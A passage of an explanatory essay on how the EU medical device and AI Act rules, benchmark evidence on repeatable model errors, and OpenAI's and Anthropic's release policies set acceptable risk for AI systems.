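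The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 is stricter about known flaws. Makers must reduce risks "as far as possible", which the regulation defines as reducing them without making the balance of benefit and risk worse. They must start with safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and rely on warnings only for the risks that remain. A maker that could retrain its scan reader therefore couldn't just print a warning about implants on the box. Unlike ALARP, the rule has no exception for a cost grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

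The regulation sensibly exempts changes whose harms would outweigh their benefits. For example, the maker could catch more cancers by programming the software to flag any scan that looked slightly unusual. If that found 30 more cancers but sent 5,000 healthy women for biopsies, it might do more harm than good, and the duty to reduce missed cancers wouldn't require it. Retraining on more scans of women with implants has no such drawback, provided the software remains as good for everyone else. The regulation also requires the device's benefits to outweigh its risks, so a maker has to meet something like both standards. Until it has retrained the software, the maker could meet them by selling it only for women without implants.

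Article 9 of the EU's 2024 AI Act extends this approach to other "high-risk" AI, including systems that select job applicants or grade exams. It requires makers to look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout a system's life, and to eliminate or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and overall. The scan reader's 100 fewer missed cancers would help show that the overall risk is acceptable, but the maker would also have to show that the risk from the implant flaw is acceptable on its own.

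The article doesn't define "acceptable" or mention human performance. Makers must test their systems against measures and probability thresholds they set beforehand, and consider whether the systems could harm children or other vulnerable groups. A maker could still choose a lenient threshold, as under Norway's offshore oil rules. The article also covers only risks the maker can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so "reasonably" again leaves room for argument about cost.

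These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The delay matters less for those products because the older laws still apply. Hiring systems have no equivalent product safety law. Article 9 mostly does not cover cars, which remain under the EU's vehicle rules.

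Both American and European law define a medical device by its maker's intended use. A company that sells a chatbot as a general assistant may therefore avoid the device rules even if millions of people ask it about chest pain.

### Why a general-purpose model has no clear baseline

A risk balance for a general-purpose model, like the one for driving, would require a list of the model's tasks, each task's share of use, and the human error rate for each. Users find new tasks every day, and the shares shift when the company changes the price or adds a feature. The human error rate depends on who would otherwise have done the work. A person who asks a model to check a contract might otherwise have hired a lawyer, asked a friend or signed without reading it.

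The harms are also hard to add up. Injuries from crashes vary, but the harms from a model's mistakes vary more, from a broken website to a lost job or a fatal drug dose. Any overall score has to weight these harms, and a model's score can improve when it gets better at common, harmless tasks but worse at rare, dangerous ones. Some harms don't replace human mistakes. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the relevant comparison is with what the attacker could have done without it.

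Requiring a model to handle easy tasks at least as reliably as people do might seem simpler, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether it is. The exam starts from 136 questions that people find easy but at least one recent model had got wrong, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each has three variants that test the same skill with different details, making 544 questions in total. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

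The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. They averaged 85.8 per cent on the stricter score, which is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in all. A single wrong answer can lower this score sharply. If a model answers three of the questions perfectly and gets the fourth right on five tries out of six, it scores only one third for that family, because two thirds of the possible sets of four tries include the wrong answer.

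Four people answered each original question with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and Kelly and colleagues kept a family of questions only if at least three of them were right. People also made mistakes, and even on the questions that were kept, individuals were right 90.8 per cent of the time. The best models make fewer mistakes per try than a typical person, on questions chosen because people find them easy and models had failed them. If all errors were equally harmful, those models would meet the net-benefit threshold. Nobody tested whether a person could give 16 correct answers in a row.

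But the models make different mistakes from people. Across 19 types of question, models tended to do worse on the types that people found easier, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures. Problems with seeing accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers. This is encouraging for a doctor who works with AI, since a person can easily catch many of its errors, but less so for someone who relies on AI because she can't see the picture herself.

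Many of these mistakes are repeatable, which is part of the definition of a known design flaw. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time. If its errors had been random, it would have had about a 70 per cent chance of answering a question correctly 16 times in a row. It actually did so for 92.4 per cent of questions, because it got a few wrong nearly every time and almost all the others right. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

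A maker may still find such a flaw harder to describe than a car's tendency to pass stopped school buses. Among the 12 best models, most of the question families with any failures had them on only one of the four questions. The maker would know that the model fails on a certain picture but not which other pictures will cause it to fail. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions produced only 11 wrong answers in total. Competing models can evidently share a weakness, so asking a second chatbot is a weaker check than asking a second person.

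Under a strict deontic design standard, developers could hardly release any general-purpose model, because testers can always find another repeatable failure and retraining could usually remove it. Restrictions on use are also harder to enforce for these models than for cars. For example, a developer can tell users not to rely on its model for counting tablets, but it has no simple way to stop them.

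### What developers require before release

Developers' safety policies mostly deal with catastrophes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks whether models could help with biological, chemical or cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. Before release, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

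OpenAI measures new risk against what people could do with the tools of 2021. Using a fixed year keeps small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. If OpenAI compared each model only with its predecessor, every release might seem to add little risk, even after ten of them had made an attack far easier.

The Critical level sets a condition for going ahead, and OpenAI judges that it has already met that condition once. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company announced that it couldn't rule out that level for GPT-6 Astra, a model that might find and exploit unknown security flaws by itself. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 3 September it released Astra broadly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the Critical level and describes stronger protections.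 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was already revising the framework in August.

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI may do so only if this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, is firmer and rules out deploying a model whose residual risk is above acceptable levels until further measures have reduced it. That document covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths, much like HSE's limit for major industrial accidents. Unlike that limit, OpenAI's published tiers describe what a model can do and set no maximum probability of disaster.

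Anthropic has moved from an absolute limit on risk to a comparison. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps strict recommendations for the whole industry but no longer commits Anthropic to following them if other developers do not. The company reasons that if one careful developer stopped, less careful ones would set the pace of development, and the world might end up less safe.

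Anthropic now publishes reports on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. It may also argue that its models add little to the danger that rivals' models already create. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and a separate trust that oversees the company must approve. Some firmer promises depend on what competitors do. For example, if Anthropic has a clear lead in building AI that can automate AI research, it has promised to delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

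| Policy | Limit on risk | Compared with | Weighs benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise severe risk | Tools of 2021, and in some cases rivals' models | Not in the release test |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Residual risk must be acceptable | Tools of 2021, for biological and chemical weapons | Not in the release test |
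| Anthropic (2025) | Risk must stay below acceptable levels | No rival or human baseline | Not in the main commitment |
| Anthropic (2026) | No absolute limit that it promises to keep alone | Rivals' models | Yes |

Comparing a model with its rivals can justify a great deal of danger. Suppose either of two powerful models would create a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe each year on its own, and the two together create an 11 per cent chance. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would reduce the risk by only one percentage point. If both keep their models on the market for this reason, the risk stays at 11 per cent, though it would fall to zero if both withdrew. Human drivers are a better baseline in this respect, because they don't become more dangerous when a carmaker lowers its standards. Anthropic recognises the problem and promises to say when the absolute risk is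 high, even if its own share is small. But no company can solve the problem alone, so Anthropic also argues for outside bodies to judge every developer's safety case.

None of these policies limits how many ordinary mistakes a model may make. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 500 people a year, one at a time, the deaths would fall below OpenAI's definition of severe harm and outside Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk. The families might have a product liability claim. But the developer would mostly decide for itself whether to fix the flaw before release, and it could cite the people its model had helped without having to show what would have happened to them otherwise.
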